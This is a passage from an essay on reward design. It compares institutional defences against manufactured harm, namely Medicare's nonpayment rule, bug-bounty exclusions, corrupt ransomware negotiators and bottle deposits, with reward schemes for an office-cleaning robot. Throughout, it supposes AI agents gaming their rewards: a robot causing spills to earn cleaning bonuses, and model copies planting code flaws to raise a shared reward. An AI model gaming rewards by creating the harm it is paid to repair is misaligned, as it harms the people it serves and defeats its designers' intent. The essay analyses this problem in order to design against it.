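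All three rates were already falling before the rule took effect. Lee and colleagues estimated the rule's effect as 1.00 for bloodstream infections from central catheters, 1.03 for urinary infections from catheters and 0.99 for the pneumonia, where 1 means the rule made no difference. None differed significantly from 1. The results were similar in hospitals with many Medicare patients and hospitals with few, although those with many had more money at stake.

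*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters et al., 2015) found a more favourable result using a different database, in which 1,381 hospitals reported measures of nursing quality. After the rule took effect, the trend improved by 11 percent for the bloodstream infections and 10 percent for the urinary infections, but not significantly for falls or pressure ulcers. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because neither study had a comparison group of similar hospitals exempt from the rule, and many hospitals were running separate campaigns against catheter infections at the time.

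One reason may be that the rule rarely affected hospitals' income. *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection* (Meddings et al., 2012) found that the rule reduced payment for these infections in only 25 of 781,343 hospital stays in Michigan in 2009. Hospitals described just 2.6 percent of hospital-acquired urinary infections as catheter-related, although catheters cause most such infections. Many patients also had other diagnoses that justified the higher payment.

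Medicare added a stronger penalty in October 2014, cutting payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on hospital-acquired conditions. *Changes in Hospital Safety Following Penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals just above and just below the cutoff and found no significant improvement in safety from the penalty.

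Exclusion could still work despite these results. Hospitals weren't causing infections on purpose, so the rule had no deliberate harm to stop, and preventing infections takes effort that a small loss of income may not justify. But a designer who stops rewarding a robot for cleaning up its own spills shouldn't expect it to become more careful.

### Bug bounties

Many software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws in their products. A company's own programmers would have an incentive to write flawed code if they could also claim these bounties. In a 1995 Dilbert comic strip, a boss creates this incentive by paying his programmers for every bug they fix.

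Companies usually base the exclusion on employment. Microsoft's terms exclude its employees, their close relatives and anyone who worked there in the six months before the report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also excludes anyone who wrote the flawed code or helped get it into the product, for instance by reviewing it. Mozilla's rule suits open-source software, where volunteers contribute code and a public record shows who wrote each line, but few other harms have such a good record of their cause.

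An insider can still make a claim under a false name or through a friend. In 2022, an employee of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, copied outsiders' reports of flaws and submitted them to customers under an alias. HackerOne identified the employee within about a day of a customer's complaint by checking who had opened the reports and following the payments. A programmer who plants a flaw could collect a bounty in the same way, though this employee had not planted any.

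Companies can also pay outsiders a bounty for finding a flaw without paying them to repair it. Company staff confirm that the flaw is real and fix it. The staff don't earn the bounty, and normally only they can change the code.

### Ransomware responders who attacked companies

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Specialist firms help victims recover and negotiate with the attackers. In 2025, US prosecutors charged people who worked for two of these firms with carrying out attacks themselves.

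Ryan Goldberg worked at Sygnia, where he managed responses to cyberattacks, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at DigitalMint. According to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, Goldberg broke into victims' networks, Martin stole data and locked files, and Martino negotiated and laundered the proceeds. They used ransomware from the group BlackCat and paid it 20 percent of any ransom.

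The three attackers targeted five companies in 2023, but only one paid. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* puts that ransom at about $1.2 million, which left roughly $320,000 for each of them.

While negotiating for five of DigitalMint's clients, Martino also secretly told BlackCat's attackers how much the clients' insurance covered and how much they were willing to pay, in return for a share of the ransoms. The clients paid $75.3 million in total, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. In a chat that one client, a hotel-industry company, could see, Martino pleaded that the company was losing money and offered $1 million, but in a private channel he told the attackers to keep refusing. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

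All three pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years in prison on 30 April 2026, and Martino received 70 months that July. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that investigators had by then seized $10 million of Martino's assets. The court had also scheduled a separate hearing on restitution.

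Martino's money came from ransoms, not repair fees, so this is not a pure example of manufactured harm. He would still have gained if DigitalMint had refused to pay him for any attack he had helped with. The case still shows that someone who knows how to repair a harm may also know how to cause it, and may earn more by causing it than from the repair fee. A designer who removes a robot's gain from the repair bonus therefore also has to check whether its other rewards encourage harm.

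Watching Martino's official work would not have exposed him either. The visible chat looked like ordinary bargaining, and DigitalMint told CyberScoop that he had hidden the other channel. The firm suspended his access in April 2025, two years after the scheme began, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation.

### Charging in advance

Bottle deposits remove the need to find out who caused the harm, because the buyer pays before there is any litter. In a typical scheme, the buyer pays a 10-cent deposit on each drink, and whoever returns the empty bottle collects it. A buyer who drops a bottle and later returns it only gets the deposit back, while someone who returns a stranger's bottle earns 10 cents.

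The size of the deposit affects how many containers people return. Oregon raised its deposit from 5 to 10 cents in 2017, and the share returned rose from about 64 percent in 2016 to more than 80 percent in 2018.

The scheme fails if people can claim refunds on bottles that never carried a deposit, because the refund is then pure gain. In 2023, California prosecutors charged eight members of one family in connection with $7.6 million in refunds for containers they had allegedly brought in from Arizona, where buyers pay no deposit.

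A deposit also fails if nobody has paid it. A US law of 1977 requires coal companies to post a bond before they mine, and the regulator releases it as they restore the land. Some states let large companies guarantee the money themselves instead. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

Suppose everyone who brings coffee into the office pays a deposit of 5. If the coffee spills, the deposit goes to whoever cleans it up; otherwise, the owner gets it back. If the robot spills its own coffee and cleans it up, it gets −5 + 5 − 2 = −2. If it cleans up after a visitor, it gets the visitor's deposit, for a total of 5 − 1 = 4. But if it knocks over the visitor's cup and then cleans up, it gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as under the original bonus. Deposits therefore stop a party from causing harm in order to be paid for repairing it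 only when that party paid the deposit.

Potential-based shaping closes this gap by penalizing the robot whenever the floor becomes dirty, no matter who made the spill. But unlike a bottle refund, it adds no lasting reward for cleaning, so the robot still needs another reason to clean, such as the penalty for each time step the floor is dirty.

### Matching the rules to reward designs

Each of these institutional defences has a rough equivalent among the reward designs for the office robot.

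| Institution's defence | Similar reward design | What makes the defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit before use, refund after clean-up | Potentials | Everyone who could cause the harm has paid |
| Loss of the reward, plus damages | Repair bonus with a charge for caused harm | Someone can prove who was at fault |
| Payment calculated as if the hospital had not caused the condition | Path-specific objective | Hospitals report truthfully what patients had on arrival |
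| Different people find, fix and verify | Cutting the causal route from harm to reward | The people involved do not share money or information |

Medicare's rule resembles a path-specific objective, since both leave a harm out of the calculation if the agent caused it. The hospital still has to treat the infection because doctors have a duty to their patients. The robot has no such duty, so it will clean up after its own accidents only if the calculation starts over at each decision.

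Separating roles works best when the agent that could cause the harm earns nothing from any later step. Paying a robot to report spills instead of cleaning them would not help, because it could make a spill and report it. The designer would have to leave reporting to a system that can't touch cups, such as a fixed camera, and have someone else confirm that the floor is clean before paying the robot that cleaned it. Even then, the cleaning robot would have to be unable to make spills, or the designer would need another defence against them.

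With AI systems, the party that causes harm and the party paid to repair it may not be truly separate. A company could use one copy of a model to write code, a second to find flaws and a third to fix them. If it trains the model on the copies' combined reward, the first copy can raise that reward by planting a flaw. Rewarding each copy separately removes this link in training, but the company restores it if it keeps whichever group of copies fixes the most flaws. People at different firms can also collude, as Goldberg did with two negotiators from DigitalMint, but they have to find each other and agree on how to divide the money.

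### Courts, reputation and investigation

Institutions can work with imperfect rules because people can correct the results later. Investigators can search bank records and question witnesses. A court can decide whether the harm was an accident and take back money years after it was paid. A reward function has none of these checks unless the designer builds them in.

The timing matters most in training. By the time someone discovers that a robot made a spill on purpose, training may already have reinforced the habit. Deducting the bonus from a record of past rewards would not change the policy. The designer would have to train the robot again with the corrected reward or go back to an earlier version.

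People also respond to penalties they have only read about. A salvor can understand Article 18 without losing a reward, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to experience a penalty, or at least a good simulation of it. A language model may be able to read the rule, though training that rewards it for breaking the rule could still outweigh what it has read.

Reputation gives people another reason to behave well. A salvor with a record of suspicious accidents will find it hard to get work. Prosecutors in the ransomware case warned that the attacks could make victims less willing to hire any responder, according to American Banker. A robot loses nothing when its owner replaces it, unless its reward covers what happens afterward. Many people would also refuse to injure someone for a fee even if nobody could catch them. Landes and Posner thought altruism helped explain why so many rescuers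 act without a legal right to payment, but a designer can't assume a robot has a similar motive.

As a partial substitute, a designer can hold back each bonus until someone has checked where the spill came from. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a bonus of 5 is still worth more than the effort of cleaning if the check takes no more than 15 steps. An inspector who finds that the robot made even one spill could cancel every bonus still on hold, as the American courts did with dishonest salvors. The inspections would have to happen during training, often enough that the robot loses some bonuses.
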